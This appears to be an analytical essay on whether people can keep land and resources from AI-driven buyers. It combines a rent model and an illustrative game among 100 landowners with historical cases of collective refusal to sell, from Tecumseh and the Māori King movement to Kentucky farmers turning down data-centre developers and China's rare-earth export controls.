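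Better solar panels don't postpone the limit for long if demand grows fast. Doubling the power from each acre postpones it by less than four and a half years if demand grows 17% a year, compared with 23 years if demand grows 3% a year.

Korinek mentions nuclear fusion as another source of energy. It would need much less land than solar panels. But nearly all the electricity that machines use ends up as heat, so beyond some point more reactors would warm the planet, whatever their fuel.

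Recycling works well for a stock of machines that stays the same size, since the copper in an old machine can go into its replacement, but it can't supply everything a growing stock needs. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips last about five years. If purchases grow by 17% a year, companies buy about 2.2 times as many chips as they did five years earlier. Even perfect recycling of the old chips would then provide less than half of the material for the new ones, unless each new chip used less.

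Some of these supplies, such as solar panels and taller buildings, are available now. Paraskova quotes the head of the IEA saying that solar power met more than a quarter of the growth in world energy demand in 2025. Fusion and large-scale industry in space don't exist yet. AI might speed up both, as Restrepo hopes, but the same research could make machine demand grow faster.

### Farmland, deserts and space

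People and AI systems would also compete less for land if they needed different kinds. Masley argues that data centres rarely compete with housing, because they need large, cheap, flat plots near power lines, while housing is short in built-up neighbourhoods where land is expensive. Data centres do still cluster near cities, partly because users there get faster responses. MOST Policy Initiative, a research group in Missouri, notes that over 80% of data centres in the Great Lakes region are in metropolitan areas of more than a million people. But smaller cities and rural areas have more than a quarter of the sites now in development, and AI systems that mostly served other AI systems would have even less reason to be near people.

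In *The Limits to AIs*, a speculative essay written with the AI model Claude, Bardi argues that AI would have most use for sunny deserts, where few people have ever lived, and less for cloudy forests and river valleys. He compares this to a mountain treeline, above which grass survives because trees can't grow there. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. He accepts that AI could still cover this land with panels, but expects it to go to space instead, where a panel receives 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre around the clock, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth.

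Cheap power from space would limit what AI buyers pay for land, because nobody would pay more for a sunny plot than they would save by not generating the power in orbit. But that limit might be far above what people can afford. On Masley's figures, an acre of solar panels generates about 400,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If power from orbit cost 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour than power from panels on Earth, before rent, an AI buyer could offer $8,000 a year for that acre. American cropland rents for about $160 an acre, according to Munch. A farmer paying that rent could match the AI buyer only if power from orbit cost at most 0.04 cents more per kilowatt-hour. Salib wrote that people might be fine if power from space were nearly as cheap as power on Earth, but on these figures the two costs would have to be almost equal.

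Deserts could protect farmland better. While AI buyers can rent desert for almost nothing, they will pay extra for a field only if it saves them money on power lines or storage. This protection ends when the good deserts are full, or earlier if their owners refuse to rent them out or governments close them to development.

Moving AI systems to deserts or space would not necessarily protect the Earth's minerals. Bardi notes that geological processes have concentrated metals on Earth, which makes them easier to mine, and that copper is rare elsewhere. AI might therefore keep mining the Earth after it no longer needed the sunlight here. Bardi imagines people staying behind on a planet with little left to mine, recycling the ruins of the previous civilisation.

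### When do cheap goods raise rents?

The price of land also depends on how much money people have left to spend on it, which is why Song finds that automation raises rents only if total spending on automated goods falls.

People in the model rent land to enjoy, buy automated goods, and directly use some of the basic resource, such as energy, that companies turn into those goods. Song assumes that for every unit of the resource people use directly, they spend a fixed amount on land. Each unit that companies don't need therefore brings more spending on land with it. Since nobody can make more land, this spending only raises the rent:

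Total rent = k × (M − E)

M is the total amount of the basic resource, and E is total spending on automated goods, measured in units of that resource. The constant k is what people spend on land for each unit they use directly.

Whether E falls depends on how quickly people lose interest in having more. The table applies Song's equations to two economies in which each person has 10 units of the resource and k is 1. In both, automation makes production ten times as efficient, and competition cuts the price of the goods to a tenth of what it was.

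| | Goods per person | Spending on goods | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People soon have enough: before | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| People soon have enough: after | 17.1 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| People keep wanting more: before | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| People keep wanting more: after | 92.4 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

Bread is probably like the goods in the first economy. If its price fell to a tenth, people wouldn't eat ten times as much, so households would have money left to bid for better-placed homes. In the second economy, people buy over 11 times as many goods, so they spend more on them in total and have less left for land. If they bought exactly ten times as many, rent would stay the same.

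AI itself currently looks more like the second case. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres use more electricity than ever. Over the past year, the revenue of major AI providers grew fivefold.

Song also shows that a fixed resource doesn't have to stay valuable. If each acre could produce more and more, and people eventually wanted no more of its output, the rent could fall almost to zero. But if there is a hard limit on output and people still want more, the owners keep collecting rent. Floor space may be like the first kind, because people can add storeys. Sunlight on a field is closer to the second, because even a perfect panel can't produce more energy than it receives.

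The model's main omission is machines' need for land, which matters most in the case where the model predicts falling rents. Suppose we change Song's model so that makers of automated goods spend a fifth of their revenue on land and the rest on the basic resource. There are again 10 units of the resource, and k is 1. If people spend 5 on automated goods, production uses 4 units and leaves 6. People then spend 6 on land for themselves and the makers spend 1, so the total rent is 7 and machines occupy a seventh of the land.

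If spending on automated goods doubles to 10, production uses 8 units and leaves 2. People spend 2 on land and so do the makers. Total rent falls to 4, as Song would predict, but machines now occupy half the land. If the makers spent more than half their revenue on land, total rent would rise with spending, the opposite of Song's result.

People in this example give up land because they prefer more automated goods, and they receive the rent on any land they own. AI systems that bought land and energy for their own purposes would add demand that doesn't depend on what people want, so rents could rise even if people had all the automated goods they could use.

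## Is refusing to sell a prisoner's dilemma?

If one owner refuses to sell but her neighbours sell, AI production may expand around her anyway. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each owner does better by selling whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone sells than if no one does. Whether it is one depends mostly on how a sale harms the other owners and on how many plots the AI buyer needs.

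No author appears to have published this game for land and AI buyers, so the version below is only an illustration, with invented figures.

### A valley with 100 owners

Suppose 100 owners each earn 10 a year from a plot of land. An AI buyer offers each owner 600 for her plot, which would bring in 30 a year if she invested it at 5% interest. At that rate, the plot would otherwise be worth 200. But every sale harms each of the 100 owners by 0.5 a year, including those who have already sold.

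| | An owner who refuses has | An owner who sells has |
|---|---|---|
| No other owner sells | 10 | 29.5 |
| 39 others sell | −9.5 | 10 |
| All 99 others sell | −39.5 | −20 |

Whatever the others do, an owner is better off by 19.5 if she sells, because she gains 20 in income and bears 0.5 in harm. Her sale also does 49.5 in harm to the other 99 owners combined. If every owner considers only her own gain and harm, all 100 sell and each ends up with −20, compared with 10 if they had all refused.

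The early sellers profit at their neighbours' expense. Once 40 owners have sold, even the sellers are no better off than if nobody had.

With an offer of 30, the dilemma exists only if each sale harms every owner, including the seller, by between 0.2 and 20. Below 0.2, the 100 owners together lose less than the 20 the seller gains, so selling benefits the group. Above 20, the harm to the seller exceeds her gain, so nobody sells. The lower limit falls as the number of owners rises. With a million owners it would be 0.00002, so a harm too small for anyone to notice could still leave them all worse off if everyone sold.

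The closest published game is about customers rather than landowners. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), two people and an AI system share a single unit of money. The first person gets a benefit of 100 if she spends it on the AI's services and only 5 if she buys from the second person. But the AI never spends money on people, because it serves itself better than they could. The second person spends the money on the first person's services, so she can buy again. If she is patient enough, getting 5 repeatedly is worth more to her than getting 100 once, so she never buys from the AI. This requires her to value a benefit next round at more than about 97.5% of the same benefit today.

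She doesn't need an agreement to hold back, because she bears the whole loss if she lets the money go. She can also rely on the other person, who gets 100 by buying from her and only 80 by buying from the AI. A landowner in the valley, by contrast, bears only 0.5 of the loss of 50 that her sale causes, and her neighbours are all as tempted to sell as she is.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model, which likewise implies that people shouldn't always buy from whoever offers the most for their money, because it matters where the money goes next. The prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe is a different game, in which people and AI systems each have a reason to attack the other.

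### Does a sale harm the other owners?

The most obvious effect of a sale is on prices, and higher land prices usually benefit the other owners. Suppose tenants farm all 100 plots and the AI buyer wants land for solar panels. Each sale leaves less farmland and raises the rent on every remaining plot by 0.1. After 50 sales, the owners who sold have 30 each and the others collect 15 in rent instead of 10, so every owner has gained. The tenants on the remaining plots pay 50% more rent, and the tenants on the other 50 have lost their farms.

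The tenants have good reason to oppose these sales but own nothing they could refuse to sell, while the owners, who could stop the sales, have no reason to. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a summary focused on the case for taxing land, describes the same split across a whole economy.

Higher prices make some owners poorer, but not owners as a whole. According to Moneywise, farmers in Indiana say that inflated offers for land have made it too expensive to expand and have raised property taxes even for those who refuse to sell. But a farmer who wants more land is a buyer as well as an owner, and the neighbour who sells her a field gets the higher price. The extra tax goes to the local government.

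Owners face a prisoner's dilemma only if sales destroy something they value, rather than just transferring money. Sales could do this by bringing noise or straining the water supply, but a loss of political power would be more serious. A council that gets most of its taxes from one AI company has less reason to listen to the remaining families. If the company later persuaded the government to weaken property law, people who had already sold would suffer too, because their savings depend on the same courts.

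Sales might also speed up the expansion of AI production, so that AI buyers outbid people for everything sooner. But a sale causes this harm only if refusing would have prevented it. If the buyer can get an equally good plot nearby for the same price, refusing changes where AI production expands but not how fast.

Both of these harms are hard to quantify. If they came to a thousandth of the 0.5 in the example, the valley's 100 owners would be better off selling.

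### How many plots does the buyer need?

In the example, the AI buyer buys every plot it can. If it needs only 5 of the 100, then 96 owners have to refuse to sell to keep it from getting them. Five sales reduce each owner's payoff by 2.5, which leaves the sellers with 27.5 and everyone else with 7.5. The harm is much smaller than when everyone sells, but much harder to prevent.

The price depends on how many owners are willing to sell. If all 100 compete to supply the five plots, the offer could fall to just above 10, because each owner expects the harm to come whether she sells or a neighbour does. If 95 owners refuse for good, the other five can ask for almost as much as the land is worth to the buyer. If each plot is worth 60 a year to the buyer, selling raises an owner's income by nearly 50 instead of 20, so the more owners refuse, the more the rest can earn by selling. The refusal still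 forces the buyer to pay nearly 300 a year for land it could have had for little more than 50, which will slow its expansion if its budget is limited.

*Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (Gioino, 2026) describes a family in Mason County whose refusal to sell did not stop an unnamed AI company from assembling a site for a data centre. The company approached dozens of landowners. It offered Ida Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for her 71 acres, and her daughter, Delsia Bare, $48,000 an acre for 463 acres, when farmland in the county was selling for about $6,000 an acre. After they refused, it put together more than 2,000 acres from other owners, and the local planning commission has approved the rezoning. If the company builds the data centre, it will be next to the family's farm, and the family will have whatever noise and water problems it brings without the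 $26 million.

A buyer that needs every plot is in a much weaker position. Suppose a company wants to flood the whole valley for a reservoir to cool its machines. Every owner is now a potential holdout, someone who can block the whole purchase by refusing to sell. Assume that the harm comes only if the company builds the reservoir, and that it again costs each owner 50 a year. An owner who expects all the others to accept 30 will have 10 if she refuses and −20 if she sells, so she refuses and there is no prisoner's dilemma.

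To change her mind, the company has to offer her more than 60, which covers the 10 she gives up and the 50 of harm. Every other owner can demand the same. The project therefore goes ahead only if it is worth more than 6,000 a year to the company, and in that case no owner loses.

Buyers can get around holdouts. One way is to hide how much land they need, for example by buying through several companies, so that no owner realises she can block the project. Another is eminent domain, the state's power to force a sale for public use. Bare signed a contract to sell but soon pulled out. She said she had signed partly because she feared the company might invoke eminent domain, and partly under pressure from developers who wouldn't say who they were.

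Most AI buyers today are closer to the buyer that needs five plots. Moneywise reports that data-centre developers look for large, connected pieces of land with few neighbours who are likely to object. An owner in the middle of such a site has some power to hold out, but the developer can often redraw the boundary or go to another county. A mineral that came from only a few mines would be different, because five mine owners can reach an agreement more easily than thousands of farmers, and each would bear a large part of the harm from her own sale.

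### Keeping the land or leasing it

Keeping AI buyers out of the valley requires nearly all the owners to refuse to sell. But an owner who only wants to go on living from her farm doesn't need the others to refuse. If her 10 a year is food she grows and eats, she still has it after all her neighbours have sold, as long as they haven't sold the water too and she can pay her taxes. She can have enough to eat despite her −39.5 in the table, which means only that she would have been much better off if nobody had sold.

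She also needs property rights to hold, and the post *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues that they fail once there is enough to gain from ignoring them. If that is right, the farm won't be safe even if every owner refuses to sell.

Some owners also value their land for more than its income. Huddleston has lived on hers since she was 16 and says she doesn't need the money. If living on a plot is worth 30 a year to its owner on top of the 10 she earns from it, she has 40 if she keeps it and 29.5 if she sells, so she refuses to sell no matter what her neighbours do. In Kentucky, an offer of eight to ten times the market price wasn't enough. But a buyer that needs five plots can look for the five owners who care least about keeping theirs.

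An owner who wants the 30 a year can also lease the plot to the AI buyer at that rent and keep the title. How much leasing helps depends on the kind of harm.

| Effect of a sale | Do owners as a group lose? | Does leasing avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rents and food prices | No, the landless do | No |
| Less political power for owners | Yes | Partly, if the power comes with title |
| Noise and pressure on water | Yes | No |
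| Faster AI expansion | Only if the buyer can't easily go elsewhere | No |

If all the harm came from losing ownership of the land, the 100 owners could all lease out their plots and end up with 30 each, which is better than refusing. If it all came from how the buyer uses the land, they would end up with −20 each by leasing, the same as if they had all sold.

A short lease also gives the owner another chance to refuse. Thompson (2025) models an AI system that could steal from people and has no long-term interest in them. It trades with them on credit instead, because if it stole, they could withhold what they produce later. An owner who sells her land can no longer withhold it, but one who leases it can refuse to renew. Owners could also agree to renew only if the tenant kept to certain limits on water or power. With a 99-year lease, they would give up most of this advantage.

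### Pledges and penalties

If a sale does real harm to the other owners, they can try to change the game by agreement. A simple promise not to sell isn't enough, because each owner would still gain 19.5 by breaking it. An owner might also hesitate to promise anything while her neighbours can still sell.

A pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed removes the second problem. Suppose it needs all 100 signatures. An owner risks nothing by signing, since the pledge doesn't bind her until everyone else has signed. The last owner to decide will have 10 if she signs and −20 if she doesn't, because the pledge then fails and everyone sells. But a single owner who is deep in debt, or who wants to move away, can prevent the agreement by refusing to sign.

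A lower threshold is easier to reach but rewards owners for staying out. If the pledge needs 80 signatures and the other 20 owners sell, each signer ends up with 0 and each seller with 20. The signers are still better off than if everyone sold, when each would have −20, so an owner who knows that hers is the eightieth signature should sign. But every owner would prefer to be one of the 20 sellers, and if too many wait for others to sign, the pledge fails. Even if it succeeds, it can't stop a buyer that needs only five plots, because the 20 owners who stayed out can supply them.

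Once the pledge is in force, it needs a penalty for selling. At an offer of 30, a penalty of 20 a year is just enough to stop a signer from selling. If the offer rises to 60, she can sell, pay the penalty and still be almost 30 better off. This is a serious weakness if AI buyers' offers keep rising as their machines improve.

The owners could instead set the penalty at the harm a sale does to the other owners, 49.5 a year, and pay each of them 0.5. A buyer would then have to offer more than 60 to get a plot, and no owner would lose from the sale. This works well for harms that money can make up for, such as noise, but not if owners sell their political power bit by bit and later need it to protect the money.

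Agreements of this kind might also break competition law, which often forbids sellers to coordinate their prices. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) deals with the same obstacle for people who produce information and want to bargain jointly with AI companies. It calls on governments to clarify the rules or create safe harbours (explicit exemptions). Landowners who agreed to hold out for a higher price might need a similar exemption.

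### Covenants and common ownership

A covenant is a restriction attached to land, so it binds later buyers too. BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* describes a restriction with this effect. The farmer still owns his land and can sell it, but nobody can use it for anything except agriculture. Higher offers don't weaken such a restriction, as they would a fixed penalty, because the buyer can't put a data centre there at any price.

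Unlike a lease, a farming covenant protects the use of the land but not the title. An AI company could still buy the field and collect rent from whoever farms it, but the field would go on producing food. The covenant is therefore more useful than a lease for preventing hunger, but it helps keep AI from ending up with all the wealth only by making the land less attractive to buy.

Few owners will give up the chance of a very high price without getting something in return. The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Rezoning Processes That Transform Agricultural Districts into Data Center Developments* suggests that communities invest in farmland preservation funds to counter the pressure to sell. In the valley, such a fund would have to pay each owner at least 19.5 a year, or 1,950 in total. That is less than the 3,000 a year the owners would together lose if they all sold, but the fund would have to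 pay more as offers rose.

Restrictions on land also need somebody to enforce them. In 1999, a farming family in Texas handed over 87 acres for $10 on the condition that the city of Taylor use it as a public park, according to 404 Media's *A Farmer Donated Land to Turn into a Park*. The city sold it to a data-centre developer for $10 million in 2025.

Common ownership goes further than a covenant because it takes the decision away from individual owners. Suppose the 100 owners put their plots into a cooperative and hold equal shares. The total gain and harm from each sale stay the same, but the members now decide together and share all of the harm. If the cooperative sells one plot for 30 a year, each member gains 0.2 and loses 0.5, so all 100 vote against the sale. They would agree only if the offer exceeded 60, the price at which the gain equals the total harm.

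*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* proposes that humanity declare the future a commons, owned by everyone, and charge AI systems for any part of it they use up. The post compares this to a land value tax. The payments could provide an income to people who own no land today, which no agreement among the valley's owners would do. But the scheme needs an authority that can collect the payments from AI systems.

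A common owner can also accept a good offer, as the city of Taylor did, and is more likely to if much of the harm falls on people outside the group. If the valley's owners formed ten cooperatives of ten members each, a sale would bring the selling cooperative 20 and cost it only 5, so all ten would sell. A cooperative would refuse only if more than 40 of the 100 owners belonged to it. Countries that compete for AI investment could have the same problem, since each would receive all the income from its own sales while much of the harm from faster AI expansion fell on the others.

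## How have collective refusals to sell fared?

In the 19th century, Native Americans and the Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand, tried to keep their land by agreeing that no owner would sell alone. American farmers have turned down data-centre developers one at a time, and in 2025 China withheld rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, from buyers worldwide. In the valley with 100 owners, a refusal fails because some owners sell anyway. That happened in most of these cases too, but some of the buyers could also decide whose consent a sale needed, which the valley's AI buyer cannot do.

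### Tecumseh and the Treaty of Fort Wayne

In September 1809 William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, bought roughly three million acres for the United States at Fort Wayne. Under the *Treaty with the Delawares, etc., 1809*, the Delaware, Potawatomi, Miami and Eel River tribes received a total of $5,200 in goods and $1,750 a year. The Wea had to consent to the main sale, and the Kickapoo to a smaller one. Harrison obtained both agreements within ten weeks. The Wea gave their "full and free consent" in October, in the *Treaty with the Wea, 1809*. The Kickapoo consented in December, in the *Treaty with the Kickapoo, 1809*, for $400 a year and $800 in goods. They also sold him a further tract in the same treaty.

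The State of Indiana's *Treaty with the Delawares etc 1809* puts the immediate cost at about a third of a cent an acre, while the Citizen Potawatomi Nation puts the price at 2 cents. The yearly payments probably explain most of the gap. They came to at least $2,450 for the six tribes, which is worth $49,000 at 5% interest. Adding $6,000 in goods brings the total to just under 2 cents an acre.

Tecumseh, a Shawnee leader who was uniting tribes against further sales, confronted Harrison in August 1810. In his *Address to Governor William Henry Harrison*, he said that only a few people had made the sale, that the Wea had given in because there were so few of them, and that a chief named Winnemac had used threats. He wanted the tribes to treat their lands as "the common property of the whole". Many versions of the speech exist, according to the editors' comments in *Speech at Vincennes*. One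 of them, *Speech to Governor Harrison at Vincennes, Indiana Territory*, states the rule most plainly: "Any sale not made by all is not valid."

Harrison's own treaty contained a small version of this rule. Under it, the Miami and the Delaware had equal rights to the country along the White River, and neither could dispose of it without the other's consent. Tecumseh wanted every tribe to have the same veto over all the land. Harrison had a legal answer, because the *Supplementary Treaty with the Miami, etc., 1809* describes most of the land he had just bought as the exclusive property of one group of sellers. If that was right, the Shawnee had no legal say in the sale.

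Tecumseh could enforce his rule only by threatening the sellers. He told Harrison that his warriors would punish any chief who offered land in future, and that more purchases would lead to war between the tribes. According to the introduction to Tecumseh's *Speech to William Henry Harrison*, Harrison refused to give the land back. In September 1811, Harrison marched a thousand soldiers into Tecumseh's territory. The American Battlefield Trust's *1812* reports that while Tecumseh was away, his brother authorised an attack on the American camp. The Americans won the resulting Battle of Tippecanoe. Tecumseh then fought for the British in the War of 1812. American troops killed him in 1813, and his forces surrendered soon after.

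### The Māori King movement

The Māori refusal worked better, at least for a few years. The British recognised the Māori as owners of all the land in New Zealand, but for most of the time between 1840 and 1865 only the colonial government could legally buy it. *Conquest by Contract* (Banner, 2000) shows how cheaply a sole buyer could get land. In the Hawke's Bay district, the government paid about 6 pence an acre between 1851 and 1862. After 1865, when private buyers could compete, they paid about 27 times as much, though the quality of the land may have differed.

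By 1860 the New Zealand government had bought nearly all of the South Island. In the North Island, where most Māori lived, chiefs met in 1856 and decided to sell no more land. They chose Pōtatau Te Wherowhero as king and crowned him in 1858, according to Te Ara's *Kīngitanga*. Each tribe placed its land under the King's authority so that he could forbid sales. He had little other power, but by 1860 land sales had nearly stopped.

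Most agreements not to sell collapse quickly because, as in the valley, refusals raise the price for anyone who does sell. Banner argues that the King movement avoided this problem because the only buyer wouldn't pay more, so a tribe that sold would have received the same low price as before. Tribal custom also helped, because a sale needed a rough consensus, and a minority who supported the King could block it.

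Colonial officials treated the agreement as a threat. In 1861 the governor, Thomas Gore Browne, told a Māori assembly that it was illegal to join together to stop other people from dealing with their own property.

### One seller at Waitara

By then Gore Browne had already gone to war over a single sale. In March 1859 he announced in Taranaki that he would buy no land with a disputed title, but would not let anyone interfere in a sale unless they owned part of the land. Te Teira Manuka, of the Te Ātiawa tribe, then offered him a 600-acre block at Waitara. Wiremu Kīngi, the leading chief there, objected at once. In letters published by the National Library of New Zealand, Te Teira insisted, "I shall do as I think with my land", while Kīngi wrote that he would not agree to "our bedroom being sold".

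The governor told his officials to work out who owned each part of the block and to bargain with each owner separately. According to a history by Te Atiawa, Kīngi and others refused to claim individual shares because this would have undermined the collective interest. Claiming a share would also have meant accepting that Te Teira could sell his own, but refusing to claim one allowed officials to treat Kīngi as an outsider. In another document from the National Library of New Zealand, Donald McLean, the chief land purchase commissioner, reported that Kīngi had no right to interfere and was acting as a member of "an anti-land-selling league".

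Te Teira received a first payment of £100 in late 1859. In February 1860 an unarmed group, mainly women, stopped the surveyors, and the government declared martial law. Kīngi's supporters built a fort on the block, and in March some 500 troops bombarded it. The 600 acres can hardly have justified such a response. According to NZHistory, Gore Browne thought he had to buy the land or recognise a right that would make Kīngi the virtual sovereign of that part of the country.

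The next governor, George Grey, decided that Kīngi's side had been largely right. In an April 1863 despatch quoted in NZETC's *The Waitara Purchase*, he wrote that the purchase "ought not to be gone on with". But Taranaki Māori attacked a party of soldiers before Grey's ministers announced the decision, and the war resumed. In July Grey's troops invaded Waikato, the King's home region, and the government confiscated about 1.2 million acres there, according to Te Ara. NZHistory's *Slide to war* puts the total for the whole country at more than 4 million acres. The government took land even from tribes that had fought on its side. It later returned much of the confiscated land, though not always to the original owners, according to Boast's *Te tango whenua*.

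### How shared title became saleable

Far more land changed hands through the government's new rules about who could sell than through the war. Under the Native Lands Act 1865, private buyers could bid for Māori land once a new Native Land Court had decided who owned it. A single Māori could apply for a hearing, even if the rest of the tribe objected. The others then had to take part or risk the court giving their land to somebody else.

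The court's titles followed English law, under which each co-owner may use the whole of an undivided block. Banner imagines a tribe of 500 owners, one of whom is in debt and leases his share to a settler, who can then graze cattle on the entire block. The other 499 owners have the same right but can't afford cattle, and no court will remove the settler's. They can either tolerate him and receive nothing or sell him their shares. An owner who expects this has a reason to sell early. Banner concludes that a minority of owners, who could prevent a sale before 1865, could force one afterwards.

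This is the opposite of the cooperative in the valley, because each owner could act alone with rights over everybody's land.

The court also often put only ten names on a title, however many people owned the land. In Hawke's Bay, 250 people became the legal owners of 569,000 acres that had belonged to nearly 4,000. Parliament ended this practice in 1873 and required every owner to consent to a sale. Banner thinks the change had little effect, because a settler could still bring in his cattle and collect the signatures afterwards.

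Many of the owners who sold anyway needed money. An 1873 commission on land sales in Hawke's Bay found that nearly all the sales were made to pay off debts. Going to court created more debt, since a survey alone could easily cost 20% to 25% of what a block was worth, according to Boast. Owners who wanted to keep their land had to pay their legal costs without any money from a sale. In some districts the government let Māori landowners buy goods on credit, then took their land when they couldn't pay. By then the government could once again shut out rival bidders, so it could more or less set the price.

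Government agents bought as many shares in a block as they could, had the court divide it, and then began buying shares in the rest. Between 1865 and 1899 Māori sold about 11 million acres of the North Island through the court. They had owned more than 60 million acres of New Zealand in 1800, but by 1911 they had 7 million, much of it poor farmland.

The United States broke up shared title on an even larger scale. Banner's book *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) traces how land passed to non-Indians first by contract, then by treaty and finally by allotment, the division of tribal land into individual plots. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the head of a family typically received 160 acres. The government held this land in trust for 25 years so that nobody could buy it. It acquired the remaining "surplus" land and opened most of it to settlers.

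By the usual estimate, Native American land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy. About 60 million of the 90 million acres lost were land the government declared surplus after assigning plots to individuals. Most of the rest were plots that their owners sold, or lost over unpaid taxes, once they had full title. Sales by individual owners therefore account for at most a third of the loss.

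Even a written right of refusal could fail. Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache could give up reservation land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. When Congress opened the reservation to settlers, the Kiowa chief Lone Wolf sued, arguing that there were too few valid signatures. The Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could override the treaty regardless of the signatures.

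### Farmers and data centres

A data-centre developer can't change who owns a farm, so a farmer who refuses to sell can usually keep it. In Mason County, Kentucky, Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare refused, and so did Timothy Grosser and his son Andy, who rejected nearly $8 million for their farm on the same site, according to LEX 18's *Mason County mother, daughter reject millions as data center land dispute continues*. Financial Express' *US Kentucky family turns down $26 million land deal* reports that Timothy Grosser turned down as much as $35,000 an acre, and that the company once told him to name his own price.

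Other families in the area did sell, as BGR notes, and so did the owners of Meadowland Village, a mobile home park on the site. Its roughly two dozen residents, most of them elderly, have no say in the sale because they don't own the land. One of them, Lisa Helphanstine, told WVXU that moving will cost her more than the $50,000 her landlord is paying her (*Data center near Maysville sparks debate about land use*, 2026). She also told MacDonald that land buyers there have to take at least five acres (*'I'm being ran out of Mason County'*, 2026). The county's top official sympathised but said her landlord had the right to sell.

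The county approved the zoning in May 2026. A residents' group has sued, claiming that officials rushed the decision, and one of its members points out that the county already has industrial land the project could use. One official replied that he had to move fast because other regions wanted the project too. In October, EconoTimes' *Kentucky Family Keeps Farmland as Meta Data Center Plan Advances* (2026), citing local broadcasters, named Meta as the company behind the project and reported that the county had approved three agreements. The first phase would cover about 2,900 acres. The plan also involves tax concessions and industrial bonds, according to WinCity Voices' *Data center plans demand public scrutiny* (2026). The families have kept their farms, but they haven't stopped the data centre or moved it out of the county.

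Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old Pennsylvania farmer, turned down about $15.7 million for 261 acres. Tangermann, in *Farmer Hailed as Hero for Rejecting Huge Payment*, describes the offer as a package that included three neighbouring owners. If the developer needed all four properties, Raudabaugh was a holdout and his refusal may have ended the deal for everyone. It is unclear whether the neighbours sold anyway.

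Raudabaugh instead accepted $1.9 million from a local preservation programme for a covenant that keeps the land in farming. SlashGear's *Man Turns Down $15M To Keep AI Data Center Out* explains that his township pays for the programme through an income tax. He accepted about an eighth of the developer's offer only because he didn't want to see his farms destroyed. Meanwhile, other developers are seeking approval for three data-centre campuses in nearby Carlisle, and local officials have agreed to divide the land for one of them, which would have 18 buildings.

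These stories are a poor guide to how often owners refuse, because a farmer who turns down $15 million is more likely to make the national news than one who accepts it. Individual refusals aren't enough to keep a data centre out altogether, so some neighbours have turned to their local government. Woodford County, also in Kentucky, banned data centres permanently, as Niemeyer (2026) reports in *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center*.

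### China's rare earths

China was in a much stronger position in 2025 than any of these landowners. It mined about 70% of the world's rare earths and refined about 90%, and its government could legally bar every Chinese company from exporting them. In April, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and in May Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for about a week.

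China used the controls to bargain and continued to sell to many buyers. In June it agreed to approve licences faster. In October it announced much wider controls, but in November it suspended the new controls for a year as part of a deal in which the United States lowered some tariffs. The April licensing rules stayed in force. A single mining company could not have won concessions like these, because its customers would have bought from another mine.

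The controls also gave buyers a reason to pay for other supplies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium, one of the seven controlled metals, in Malaysia. After China interrupted supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan helped to finance Lynas and, over roughly a decade, reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

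Other countries have rare earths in the ground but have been short mainly of refineries, which they can build. China's leverage is therefore likely to shrink the more it refuses to sell. Landowners face less of this problem because nobody can build more land, but no single government controls 90% of the world's land.

### Why some refusals held

| Case | Whose refusal counted? | Could the buyer go elsewhere? | Could the buyer change the rules? | Result |
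|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tecumseh's confederacy | Only that of the tribes Harrison recognised as owners | Yes, to more willing tribes | Yes | The sale stood |
| King movement before 1865 | Any sizeable minority of a tribe | Less and less | Yes | Sales nearly stopped, then war |
| Māori after 1865 | In practice, nobody's | Not needed | It already had | About 11 million acres sold by 1899 |
| US allotment | Each owner's, for one plot | Yes, to surplus land | Yes | About 90 million acres lost |
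| Mason County farmers | Each owner's, for one farm | Yes, to other farms | Only through public authorities | Farms kept, project advancing |
| China's rare earths | One government's | Slowly | No | Concessions from buyers |

Whether a refusal held depended less on the number of owners than on how many of them had to agree to a sale. The Māori King movement nearly stopped land sales across much of the North Island, despite the many owners involved, because a minority could block each sale. William Henry Harrison was able to buy land because he needed only a few chiefs to agree.

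The form of title also mattered, which the valley example leaves out. A minority could protect everyone's land when a tribe had to agree as a whole, but owners of separate plots, as in Kentucky, can each protect only their own. The undivided shares that the Native Land Court created protected neither the group nor the individual, because one owner in debt could let a stranger onto all the land. People who want to hold land in common against AI buyers would therefore need rules that stop members from selling or leasing their shares to outsiders.

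But the colonial buyers could change such rules, which is where the comparison with AI buyers is weakest. Harrison and Gore Browne governed the territory where they bought land, and both had troops. Gore Browne also saw Kīngi's refusal as a challenge to British rule, so he couldn't just buy a different 600 acres. The people running a data-centre company mainly want a site with good power lines. They have to respect Huddleston's title, and if she refuses to sell, they can redraw their plans. They can ask a county for new zoning or a state to use eminent domain, but they can't approve either themselves. The colonial cases are a closer guide to what might happen if AI buyers gained control of a government.

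The Māori also got worse prices than landowners can get today, because they sold to a government that kept out other bidders. Banner argues that they would have ended up much poorer even if they had invested all the proceeds wisely. Landowners today can sell to competing companies for several times what a farmer would pay, so a sale need not ruin them. But competition makes a joint refusal harder to maintain, because an owner in Mason County who sells anyway can become a millionaire. The King movement held partly because a tribe that sold despite the refusal gained nothing extra.

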